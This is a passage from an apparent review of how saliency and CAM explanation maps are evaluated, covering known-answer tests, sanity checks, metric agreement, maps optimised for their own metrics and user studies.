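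The contrastivity test is relevant to shared regions because it uses two species that each share two different parts with the pictured bird. One might share its beak and wings, and the other its tail and feet. The map for the first species should give more weight to the beak and wings than the map for the second, and less weight to the tail and feet. Guessing would score 0.5. The beak is real evidence for the first species even though the pictured bird belongs to another, so a correct map of the first species' logit includes it.

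Removing one part at a time can still give the wrong importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network, removing just one may hardly change the logit, as with the photograph of two dogs. This could happen because the dataset uses only 50 of the 2,592 combinations, so fewer than five parts can identify some species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they measure importance as if the network processed each part separately.

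### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues set their networks' weights themselves to avoid uncertainty about what a network has learned. Their main network classifies images of coloured patches on a plain background by which colour covers the most pixels. It detects each colour, counts its pixels and uses the count as that colour's logit. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally. Softmax makes the pixels of other colours count against the target, so the correct map has both positive and negative values.

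The researchers also built a version that imitates how trained networks can react to unfamiliar images. It has extra channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the counting stage through random connections. If a metric fills removed pixels with such a colour, the output changes unpredictably.

They ranked explanation methods by how well their maps matched the correct one, and compared this ranking with those of three metrics. Besides insertion and deletion, they used Sensitivity-N, which removes sets of N pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of the pixels' map values. The rank correlations with the correct ranking were:

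| Reaction to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

This is direct evidence that a network's reaction to strange fills can make the metrics less accurate. Insertion's rankings were almost unrelated to the correct ranking, even though Picard and colleagues had found them fairly steady across fills, so steadiness does not show that a metric is accurate.

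Unfamiliar colours aren't the only cause, because insertion reached only 0.42 without them. Saturation may be another. Restoring ten red pixels gives "red" a logit of 10 and the other colours 0. With three colours, the softmax probability of "red" is then already 0.9999. If insertion tracks that probability, a map could rank those ten pixels correctly and the remaining red pixels badly, and still get a nearly perfect score.

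Grad-CAM passed the researchers' test for finding pixels that support the target, with an F1 score above 0.5 against a smoothed version of the correct map. It found most of these pixels, but upsampling blurred its map, so it also marked other pixels. Integrated Gradients passed when its starting image had the true background colour, an RGB value of (20, 20, 20), and failed when that image was pure black. This small difference is easy to overlook on ordinary images, where nobody knows the right starting colour.

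A hand-built colour counter is simpler than a trained classifier, so good results on the counter may not carry over. Zhang, Li and colleagues say the test can show that a method fails on some network but can't prove that it works on all of them.

### Pairs of bird species

Kim and colleagues tested maps on real photographs by comparing bird species that differ only in known parts. The CUB-200 dataset describes each species with 312 attributes, such as a black crown. The researchers matched the attributes that differed between two species to body parts. For the fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, these were the head and the wing. They then used marked points on each photograph to make a mask of the differing parts, and kept the 191 pairs that differed in at most three parts.

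For each photograph, they made one map for each species in the pair and took the absolute difference between the two maps. Regions that support both species should cancel, leaving the parts that distinguish them. They scored the difference map by average precision, which is high when pixels inside the mask rank above those outside it.

They were testing their own method, class activation latent mapping (CALM). It changes the network's final stage and training so that the network estimates, for each location, the probability that both the decisive cue is there and the image belongs to a given class. These probabilities form the map. The best-performing version trains the network to predict its own estimates of where the cue is.

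| Parts that differ | Best gradient method | CAM | CALM, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 24.1% | 30.4% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 32.2% | 36.3% |
| Mean over pairs | 21.4% | 29.6% | 34.3% |

The scores rise with the number of differing parts, but this doesn't show that the maps become more accurate. More parts make a larger mask, and even a random ranking scores higher against a larger mask.

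Some of CALM's lead over CAM may come from how the maps were scaled. Suppose the head adds 4 to the first species' score and nothing to the second's, while the body adds 2 to both. Dividing each map by its maximum gives the head and body values of 1 and 0.5 in the first map, and 0 and 1 in the second. The body's values now differ by 0.5 between the maps, although it supports both species equally. CALM avoids this because its values are probabilities on a common scale. The two methods also explain different networks, because CALM needs its own training.

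The mask is correct only if the classifier uses the differences that people listed. The classifier might instead use the birds' habitats, differences that nobody recorded, or only one of the listed parts. This makes the mask a good guess at the right answer, but less certain than the part removals in FunnyBirds.

The test also doesn't settle whether a map should show shared regions. If a method highlights the body equally for both species, the body disappears from the difference between the two maps, just as it would if neither map had highlighted it. A person who sees only one of the maps would not know which parts distinguish the species.

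Finding the parts that differ between species can be very different from covering the whole bird. The best version of CALM found the differing parts better than CAM did, but it scored 52.5 for locating birds on CUB-200, compared with 61.1 for CAM. When Kim and colleagues added up CALM's maps for all 200 species, the score rose to 65.4. The combined map covers more of the bird because different species have evidence in different parts, but it no longer shows why the network chose a particular species.

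A grid of photographs can also provide a known answer. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs, two of them from the target class, and measured how much of the map's positive value fell on those two. This assumes that evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs of that class, which is reasonable for tabby cats and sports cars. But one of their datasets pairs two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. If both dogs' coats raise the logit for "Bernese mountain dog", a faithful map of that logit highlights both dogs and scores lower as a result. A map that subtracts shared evidence would score higher, but it would show what distinguishes the breeds, not everything that raises the logit.

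### Scrambling the weights

Even without knowing the correct map, researchers can test whether a map depends on what a network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and made a new map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

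Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it traces them back through the network, produced nearly the same maps throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

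The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. Grad-CAM's maps changed too, becoming more disconnected.

Whether a map seems to change after randomisation depends partly on the similarity measure. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, and their absolute values kept a similar ranking, but the rank correlation fell to about zero when the researchers included the signs. On a measure of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for the Inception v3 network stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. A claim that a method "passes" should therefore name the measure.

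The choice of images also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise each. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the object that its network needed, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed. In a photograph with a single object, the object may contain most of the edges, so even a random network's map may highlight it.

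Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a map is good, because a random-number generator also produces a different map each time. But a method can fail the test and still score well on another metric. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, Domeniconi and colleagues gave Guided Grad-CAM an average ARCC of 0.51, close to Layer-CAM's 0.52 and above Grad-CAM++'s 0.37. ARCC never changes the weights, so it doesn't test whether a map would stay the same if they changed.

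### Do the metrics agree with each other?

A metric should at least give consistent results. Fresz and colleagues borrow a check from psychological testing, where several examiners should reach similar conclusions about the same people. They treat each image as an examiner that ranks the explanation methods, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all images give the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. They point out that a valid metric must be consistent, but a consistent metric may not measure the right thing. For example, a metric that added up a map's brightness could rank methods very consistently.

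In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues checked whether 14 metrics agreed with each other. They used nine real methods, including Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Layer-CAM and Poly-CAM, and three dummy maps that did not depend on the network: random values, the output of an edge filter, and a bright blob at the centre of every map. They tested 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

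They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If p pairs of methods have the same order under both metrics, q pairs have opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

τ = (p − q) / (p + q)

They called two metrics potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, which means the metrics order at least 95% of pairs the same way.

| Metrics compared | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
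|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures of how concentrated a map is | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Largest and average change after small changes to the image | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Change after scrambling the weights, and after switching the class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Reporting both measures of concentration therefore adds almost no information beyond reporting one. The metrics meant to test faithfulness agreed much less. No two of them were significantly correlated in all three settings, so a method's rank can depend on which faithfulness metric a paper uses.

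Rankings can also depend on the fill, the values that replace the removed pixels. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random fill on ImageNet with ResNet-50. For deletion, the agreement between rankings with different fills sometimes fell below 0.2. For selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, it stayed above 0.85. Patches may be less sensitive to the fill because they hide whole features instead of scattered pixels.

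The dummy maps exposed weaknesses in several metrics. The random map scored well on tests of whether a map changes when the weights are scrambled, for the reason given above. The central blob scored well on two tests of stability because it never changes. On ResNet-50, deletion and Selectivity ranked the random map highly, and another faithfulness metric ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummy maps near the bottom.

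Expecting every dummy to come last is slightly too strict. Photographers usually put the subject near the middle, so a central blob made without the network may still cover much of what the network uses. The study also didn't include Average Drop or ROAD, so it doesn't show how they would have ranked the dummies.

But a random map is too easy for a new method to beat. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that researchers should compare each method with the best-scoring trivial map. On ordinary photographs, that may well be the central blob. If a CAM can't beat it on a metric, the CAM's score on that metric is no evidence that it shows anything about the network.

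## What happens when a map is optimised for its metric

Researchers can use a metric to produce maps as well as to score them. This usually raises the scores, but it risks running into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. A metric that ranks ordinary CAM methods sensibly may still give misleading scores to maps optimised for it, because optimisation favours any map that scores well, including maps unlike those on which researchers tested the metric.

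There is a good argument for optimising a map for its metric, but it only works if the metric stays valid for the optimised maps. Every explanation method rests on someone's assumption about what makes a region important, and optimising a valid metric replaces that assumption with the property people wanted. Engineers similarly train classifiers to get labels right, and nobody calls the resulting accuracy an exploit. How doubtful the metric's validity is for optimised maps depends largely on how closely the method's objective matches the metric and how freely the method can change the map.

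### Score-CAM's weights resemble Average Drop

Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, write the quantity behind Score-CAM's weights as

C_k = f_c(X ⊙ H_k) − f_c(X_b)

Here f_c is the model's score for the target class, X is the image, H_k is the k-th feature map after upsampling and scaling, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and X_b is a blank image. Average Drop masks the image with the finished map in the same way, so Score-CAM gives more weight to feature maps that would score well on Average Drop on their own.

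However, no step in Score-CAM tests the finished map. Suppose a model's confidence in "car" is 0.1 when shown only the wheels, 0.1 when shown only the windscreen and 0.9 when shown both. The road alone gives 0.2, because cars usually appear on roads, but adding it to the wheels and windscreen does not raise the confidence. Score-CAM gives the road the largest weight, although a map of the wheels and windscreen would have a much lower Average Drop. The similarity between Score-CAM's weighting and Average Drop probably helps it on this metric, but Score-CAM falls well short of optimising the metric.

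### RefineCAM: a design chosen by its score

A metric can also influence how a method is designed. Domeniconi and colleagues proposed RefineCAM in the same paper as the composite score ARCC. RefineCAM makes a CAM from each of several layers and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a pixel stays bright only if every layer's map highlights it. This is meant to use the deep layers to clean up the sharper but noisier map from a shallow one.

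The researchers tried three ways of combining maps in RefineCAM on 100 ImageNet photographs. They kept multiplication because it had the highest ARCC for four of the five CAM methods. They used ARCC again, on 1,000 photographs, to argue that RefineCAM's maps are better than unrefined ones.

One rejected alternative was the geometric mean, which takes the N-th root of the product of N maps. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so multiplication and the geometric mean have the same ROAD score. Any difference in ARCC must come from coherency or complexity, the parts that measure self-consistency and brightness. With Layer-CAM, multiplication had an ARCC of 0.74 and the geometric mean 0.70.

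Brightness alone could produce a difference of that size. A pixel with a value of 0.5 in each of four maps drops to 0.06 when the maps are multiplied but stays at 0.5 under the geometric mean. If coherency is 0.9 and ROAD is 0.6, lowering complexity from 0.55 to 0.16 raises ARCC from 0.60 to 0.76. The choice of multiplication is therefore not evidence of which pixels the model used.

The comparison with unrefined maps is more informative, because refinement does change the order of the pixels. Refinement raised ARCC in 13 of 20 combinations of method and network, including Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18, where the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51. But it lowered the score for Guided Grad-CAM on all four networks, and for ShapleyCAM on Swin-Tiny the score fell from 0.28 to 0.09. The abstract nevertheless says that RefineCAM "consistently outperforms existing methods".

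The unrefined maps all came from the shallowest layer, where CAMs are noisy, so they were also easy to beat. Comparing RefineCAM's maps with the masks from the *Where's Waldo?* test would have been a more independent check, but Domeniconi and colleagues report only ARCC for RefineCAM.

### SyCAM: searching for a formula

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' system, SyCAM, automates the choice of formula. The user supplies a metric, and SyCAM searches for the formula whose weights score best on it. Its building blocks are averaged gradients, the largest 5, 10, 20 or 50 of those gradients, Score-CAM's weights and Ablation-CAM's weights. It combines them by addition, multiplication and ReLU, discards formulas that appear equivalent, and tests the rest on growing sets of images. To replace the current best, a formula must have a higher average score and score higher on at least half of the images.

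Luque-Cerpa and colleagues argue that users want different things from a map and that a metric lets them state their aim explicitly, instead of choosing a method by intuition. They tested this on about 3,900 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Their versions of insertion and deletion measure the average change in confidence, so higher is better for both. With ten perturbation steps, the results were:

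| Network and metric | Best existing method | Its score | Best formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, deletion | Ablation-CAM | 0.1836 | 0.1883 |
| VGG-19, deletion | Ablation-CAM | 0.1824 | 0.1825 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | Ablation-CAM | 0.3601 | 0.3619 |
| VGG-16, insertion | Score-CAM | 0.0320 | 0.0320 |
| VGG-19, insertion | Score-CAM | 0.0346 | 0.0346 |
| ResNet-50, insertion | Grad-CAM | 0.2287 | 0.2296 |

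The search returned Score-CAM for insertion on both VGG networks. Score-CAM, which shows the model one highlighted region at a time, was also the best existing method on insertion for two of the three networks. Ablation-CAM, which removes feature maps, was the best existing method on deletion. A method's rank may therefore reflect how closely its weighting rule resembles the test.

The gains are tiny, and the paper describes no separate set of test images. The search generated more than 1,000 formulas in its first three rounds, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Giving the search more building blocks produced a larger gain. Using only gradients, it reached an Average Drop of 20.5% on VGG-16, the same as Grad-CAM++. When it could also use the weights from Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, it reached 15.6%, but Score-CAM alone already had 16.2%.

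The choice of metric matters more when the target is an outline drawn by a person. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also searched for formulas whose maps best matched the infected areas that experts had marked on chest X-rays. The best formula put only 16.1% of the map inside the marked area, compared with 15.7% for Grad-CAM. It used the fifth power of the gradients, which makes the largest weights dominate.

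On one X-ray, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ gave high importance to a region outside the patient's body, while the new formula's map was more concentrated on the infection. The paper presents this as an improvement, but if the classifier did use something outside the body, like the printed cross in the earlier example, the search has selected a formula that hides the fault. Optimising such a metric makes the map more plausible whether or not the model uses the marked area.

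### Optimising the map for one image

SyCAM has to use one formula for many images, while Opti-CAM, from the paper that introduced Average Gain, chooses new weights for every image. It makes a map from the current weights, multiplies the image by it, runs the network, and adjusts the weights to raise the target class's logit. This objective is nearly the same as what Average Drop and Average Gain measure. The original confidence is fixed for each image, so any rise in confidence on the masked image lowers Average Drop or raises Average Gain.

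The Opti-CAM paper reports much better scores than other CAM methods on these metrics. This shows that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence that the maps are faithful, because the model's confidence can also rise when a map hides evidence for competing classes. Opti-CAM has limited freedom, since it can only combine a layer's existing feature maps. On ResNet-50 these have 7 × 7 cells each, too few to draw fine patterns on the image.

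*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over regions instead. Its method, TRACE, divides an image into regions, 64 in the ImageNet tests, and looks for the k regions that give the highest response when the model receives only those. It samples many sets of k regions, keeps the best ones and samples more sets like them. TRACE can return the best set by itself or use it to start a full ranking, which the paper scores by insertion and deletion.

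Gu and colleagues argue that faithfulness has to be tested by changing the image and measuring the response, so a search that does this directly is the right starting point. In one of their examples, starting with TRACE's regions raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. An increase is expected because the search maximises a point on the insertion curve.

The masks also corrected wrong answers from two models that answer questions about images. A single mask corrected 94.4% of the cases for one model and 96.0% for the other. This is useful, but it isn't independent evidence of faithfulness, because success again depends on how the model responds to a masked image.

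### Training a network to make the maps

Searching separately for every image is slow. Two recent methods train a second network, the explainer, to produce the maps.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains an explainer to imitate maps from existing methods. It generates maps with up to 14 methods, removes near-duplicates and keeps only those that pass a threshold on each of ten faithfulness metrics. Training then shifts towards a second goal: when random sets of image patches are hidden, the sum of their map values should correlate with the fall in the model's output. The paper ranks the explainer against the existing methods on the same ten metrics that filtered its training maps. The explainer had the best average rank, or tied for it, on all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

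Guo and colleagues defend the second goal by proving that a map with the highest possible correlation for every collection of hidden sets would be optimal on all ten metrics. Such a map could be used in place of the missing correct answer, but for some images no such map exists.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a lead, and either dog is enough for the label "dog". Hiding one dog doesn't change the confidence, hiding the lead lowers it by 0.1, and hiding both dogs lowers it by 0.8. The lead must therefore have a higher map value than either dog. Hiding the left dog and the lead lowers the confidence by only 0.1, so the two dogs must have a higher total value than the left dog and the lead. That requires the right dog to have a higher value than the lead, which is a contradiction.

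An explainer can have a good average rank and still score poorly. On ImageNet with the transformer DeiT, the explainer's correlation on the metric closest to its training goal was 0.026, which is close to zero, compared with 0.788 on a small table of health measurements. It ranked first on ImageNet because the alternatives were worse on average, so ranking first doesn't make its maps faithful.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its explainer, AHA, directly on deletion and insertion, using the deletion score minus the insertion score as the loss. Both scores are hard to train on because they depend on sorting regions by value. If three regions have values of 0.9, 0.50 and 0.48, raising the third to 0.49 leaves the order and both scores unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal that the change was in a useful direction. AHA replaces the sorted list with a soft version in which the second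 and third regions both count partly as second, so small changes in value have small effects on the score.

According to the AHA paper, an explainer trained on single pixels could find fine patterns that exploit weaknesses in the particular network. AHA therefore ranks square regions during training, with 7 to 28 along each side of the image, varies the grid's size and position, and penalises isolated bright spots. The paper argues that direct optimisation avoids both hand-made rules and the biases of other explanation methods, but acknowledges that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality.

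Both explainers can produce a map without running the classifier. That makes them fast, but if someone changed the classifier without retraining the explainer, the map would stay the same.

### Ensemble Quantile Optimization and pathway rerouting

In an experiment at the University of Texas at Austin, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested what happens without safeguards. Their paper, *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, presents a method that optimises the whole insertion curve and then examines how the network produced the high scores.

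Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) makes five nested masks for each image, which keep about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. EQO adjusts the masks to raise the target class's logit, with a penalty for keeping more or less of the image than required. The final map is the average of the five masks, so a pixel in all of them gets a value of 1 and a pixel in only the largest gets 0.2. EQO isn't a CAM method, because it sets a value for every pixel instead of combining feature maps.

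On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO had by far the highest insertion scores, at 0.729 on VGG-16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But EQO's maps were scattered specks. In a test on 100 images, the largest connected patch contained on average only 2.4% of the top-ranked pixels. EQO also had the worst deletion scores of all the methods on ImageNet.

Zhang and McMillan then gave EQO an entirely black image and targeted each of the 999 classes that the network had not predicted for it. After EQO applied its mask, VGG-16 predicted the target class in 94.7% of trials, ResNet-50 in 97.1%, and the transformer DeiT-Small in 99.5%.

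A mask can do this because the fill was the network's zero input, which is mid-grey under the usual ImageNet preprocessing. By mixing black and this grey in different proportions, the mask can draw a pattern in shades of grey. The black image contains no evidence for "husky" or "teapot", so the mask must have supplied whatever the network responded to. The black-image result therefore shows that EQO can create evidence that isn't in the image. It doesn't show how much of the insertion score came from such patterns, because the insertion test uses only the order of the pixels.

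### How much of the score survives

Zhang and McMillan call the suspected fault pathway rerouting: the masked image recovers the original prediction, but through features that the network didn't rely on for the original photograph. To test for it, they first find the channels, or feature maps, that supported the original prediction. They set one channel in the last feature block to zero at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the target's probability most, until that probability is at most half of its original value. Then they repeat the insertion test with those channels still at zero. The ratio is

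ρ = (insertion score without the channels) / (ordinary insertion score)

If a map's insertion score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, ρ is 0.4. A high ratio means that the score hardly depends on the channels behind the original prediction. The results on ImageNet were:

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 ρ | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
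| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.358 | 0.553 | 0.421 |
| Score-CAM | 0.486 | 0.361 | 0.554 | 0.418 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

EQO's partial images keep about 80% of their score when the channels are removed, while the full photograph, by construction, keeps at most half of its confidence. The partial images therefore probably don't recover the prediction in the same way as the full photograph. Score-CAM's ratio is similar to Grad-CAM's, so the similarity between Score-CAM's weights and Average Drop doesn't seem to cause rerouting.

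Removing the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the number of channels doesn't explain the falls. EQO's ratio also stayed far above the others on VGG-16 when the researchers changed the layer or the stopping point. On bird photographs, EQO's insertion score was only slightly higher than Grad-CAM's (0.783 against 0.743), but its ratio was much higher (0.736 against 0.482). A small lead in insertion can therefore hide a large difference in how the network reaches its output.

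The ratio can be misleading because softmax probabilities saturate. Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit leads by 2 on the original photograph. Removing channels that contribute 2 to that lead lowers the target's probability from 0.88 to 0.50. If the lead is 10 on a masked image, removing channels that contribute 2 leaves the probability above 0.999. The ratio would be close to 1 even if the network still used all the original features on the masked image and merely added others. A high ρ therefore shows that the score stays high without the original channels, but the network may still be using them.

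A second check compares the network's internal activations for the masked images with those for the original photograph. Cosine similarity measures whether the same features are active in similar proportions, and mean squared error also reflects how strongly they are activated. In VGG-16's last feature block, EQO's masked images had a cosine similarity of 0.344 and a mean squared error of 3.62, compared with 0.640 and 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. This supports the idea that EQO's masked images activate different features from the original.

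The check is less clear on ResNet-50, where EQO had a higher cosine similarity than Integrated Gradients (0.592 versus 0.485) but also a larger error. Every partial image changes the activations somewhat, so low similarity alone doesn't identify rerouting. Zhang and McMillan diagnose rerouting only when a high insertion score comes with a high ratio, large changes in the activations and success on the black image.

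### ClipGrad and its cost

The repair, ClipGrad, leaves the classifier unchanged but limits how EQO may improve its masks. At each step, EQO computes how the activations would have to change to raise the target's logit. The strict version of ClipGrad ignores any change that would move an activation further from its value on the original photograph. For example, if a unit's value was 3 on the original and is now 2, the optimiser may follow a signal to raise it but not one to lower it. The looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original.

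The strict version lowered EQO's success on black images to 0.1% on both networks and brought its ratios back to the level of ordinary methods. In a separate test, none of its 300 maps was badly fragmented, while all 100 of EQO's were.

ClipGrad also removed most of EQO's gain in insertion score. Without it, EQO led Grad-CAM by 0.276 on VGG-16 and 0.286 on ResNet-50. Strict ClipGrad cut these leads to 0.059 and 0.027, reductions of about 79% and 91%. The looser version left leads of 0.113 and 0.063. Some of the lost score may have been real improvement, since ClipGrad can also block harmless changes. But most of EQO's advantage depended on activation changes that ClipGrad prevents.

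Goodhart's law also applies to ClipGrad, the repair. ClipGrad restricts the activations directly, so similar activations are no longer independent evidence that it works. The ratio is better evidence because ClipGrad doesn't optimise it, but it can still be normal when the method fails. A third version of ClipGrad, which blocks only decreases, had a normal ratio of 0.424 on VGG-16 but still produced the requested class from 95.2% of black images. On DeiT-Small, where the researchers hid image patches instead of channels, the ratio didn't distinguish EQO (0.453) from two existing methods (0.467 and 0.462).

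These results don't show that Opti-CAM or SyCAM reroutes anything. Zhang and McMillan didn't test either method, and EQO can change every pixel separately. They say ROAD's fill may limit the effect, but they didn't test EQO with it.

### An earlier case in text classification

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) had already shown, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, that such scores can easily rise for language models without a better explanation. They examined two metrics from the ERASER benchmark, where an explanation is a set of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness, which is much like deletion, is the fall in confidence when those words are removed. Sufficiency, which is much like insertion, compares the confidence on the highlighted words alone with the confidence on the full text.

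The researchers changed the model instead of the explanation. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a normal text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words missing. The system passed normal texts to the original model, and for the other two kinds it returned whatever confidence would give the best score. If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the comprehensiveness score is 0.3. Returning 0% for the shortened text raises the score to 0.7.

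On film reviews, this trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The random words then scored higher than any of the real methods had without the trick. The predictions and explanations for normal texts stayed the same.

Hsia and colleagues showed that the scores depend on how a model treats inputs that no user would submit. They rigged the model, so their result doesn't suggest that published methods inflate their scores in this way. They also got high scores on a second set of metrics, EVAL-X, by hiding the answer in the explanation. An explainer could, for example, highlight a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The masks that EQO draws on black images work similarly, because the network predicts the class from the pattern itself.

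### Telling improvement from exploitation

The most accessible evidence is a score on a metric that the method didn't optimise. *Learn to Rank* provides several for a vision transformer, using the same 5,000 photographs throughout. MDA optimises a separate map for each image using insertion and deletion. TIS and ViT-CX measure how the model responds when patches are hidden, without optimising a metric. Higher is better in both columns:

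| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |

The gap between ViT-CX and TIS is about 0.08 in both columns, so the two scales are roughly comparable. MDA beats TIS by 0.059 on the metrics it optimises but loses by 0.045 on ROAD. AHA beats TIS by 0.151 on the metrics it optimises but by only 0.012 on ROAD, so most of its lead seems to be specific to those metrics or to the fill. Even the remaining 0.012 is not strong evidence of better explanations, because ROAD is close to insertion minus deletion with a different fill.

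AHA did worse than TIS on Average Drop, a metric that differs more from AHA's training goal. AHA scored 15.9% on the full set of 50,000 validation photographs, against 11.2% for TIS. AHA beat TIS and came close to MDA on overlap with object outlines, which was tested with another transformer. That is a different kind of test, but it only shows that AHA finds objects.

Another useful control is a map made for the wrong network. *Learn to Rank* used an explainer trained for one transformer, ViT-B/32, to explain another, ViT-B/16, and the explainer's insertion-minus-deletion score fell only from 0.715 to 0.650. That is still higher than the 0.624 MDA scored when optimised for the correct network. The paper presents this transfer as useful and suggests that accurate classifiers rely on similar evidence, which is plausible. But the result also means that a map can beat a good method on this metric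 without reflecting anything specific to the network it is supposed to explain.

The researchers tested this more directly by planting a shortcut. They added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and retrained ViT-B/16, which then recognised every sunglasses image that contained a circle. AHA's explainer, trained on the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The researchers then adjusted the explainer for up to five steps on each image, using the retrained classifier's insertion and deletion scores, and the map moved towards the circle.

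Optimising the metric made the map more faithful here because it added information about the classifier that the explainer lacked. The evidence consists of example images, with no measured success rate, but it is more convincing than a higher insertion score because the researchers knew what the map should show.

A researcher could run a control similar to the black-image test on ordinary photographs by optimising a map for a class that isn't in the picture, such as "teapot" for a photograph of a husky, and scoring it by insertion. If the score is nearly as high as for "husky", the method can produce high scores without evidence for that class in the image. For methods with less freedom, such as SyCAM, testing on new images is the more important control, since a formula chosen from a thousand candidates may score well only on the images used to choose it.

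## Whether higher scores help people

A map can score well on every metric described so far without anyone looking at it. Engineers and doctors use maps for tasks such as predicting what a classifier will do with a new image or deciding whether to accept its label. Researchers can test whether a map helps by measuring how well people do such a task with and without it.

### Performance and preference

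Three kinds of task are common. In a prediction task, people study images and their maps, then guess what the classifier will output for new images. In an error-catching task, they see an image with the classifier's label and say whether the label is right. In a decision task, they make their own judgement, such as a diagnosis, with the classifier's help.

Other studies ask people what they think of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. They then chose the map they found easiest to understand.

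Such answers show which maps people like, but people can confidently misread a map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. The researchers knew the approximate answer because they had controlled the training data. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

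### Catching a classifier's mistakes

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether localisation scores predict how well people catch errors. They showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the label that ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half the participants saw ImageNet photographs and the rest saw dog breeds.

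Some participants got no explanation. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the highest confidence in the target class. A fourth group saw a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, made without the classifier, and a fifth saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. Average accuracy was:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
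|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to how well people did. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation, although the method directly optimises the model's confidence.

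These averages weight hard cases heavily, because two thirds of the photographs had wrong labels, half of them through deliberate tampering. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the untampered ImageNet photographs to match how often each kind occurs, the heatmaps looked more useful. Accuracy was 84.8% without a heatmap and roughly 87% to 89% with one. But the heatmap made without the classifier also helped, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

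The researchers then compared localisation scores with people's accuracy on 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with IoU, 0.21 with the pointing game and 0.15 with finding a correct box. IoU therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

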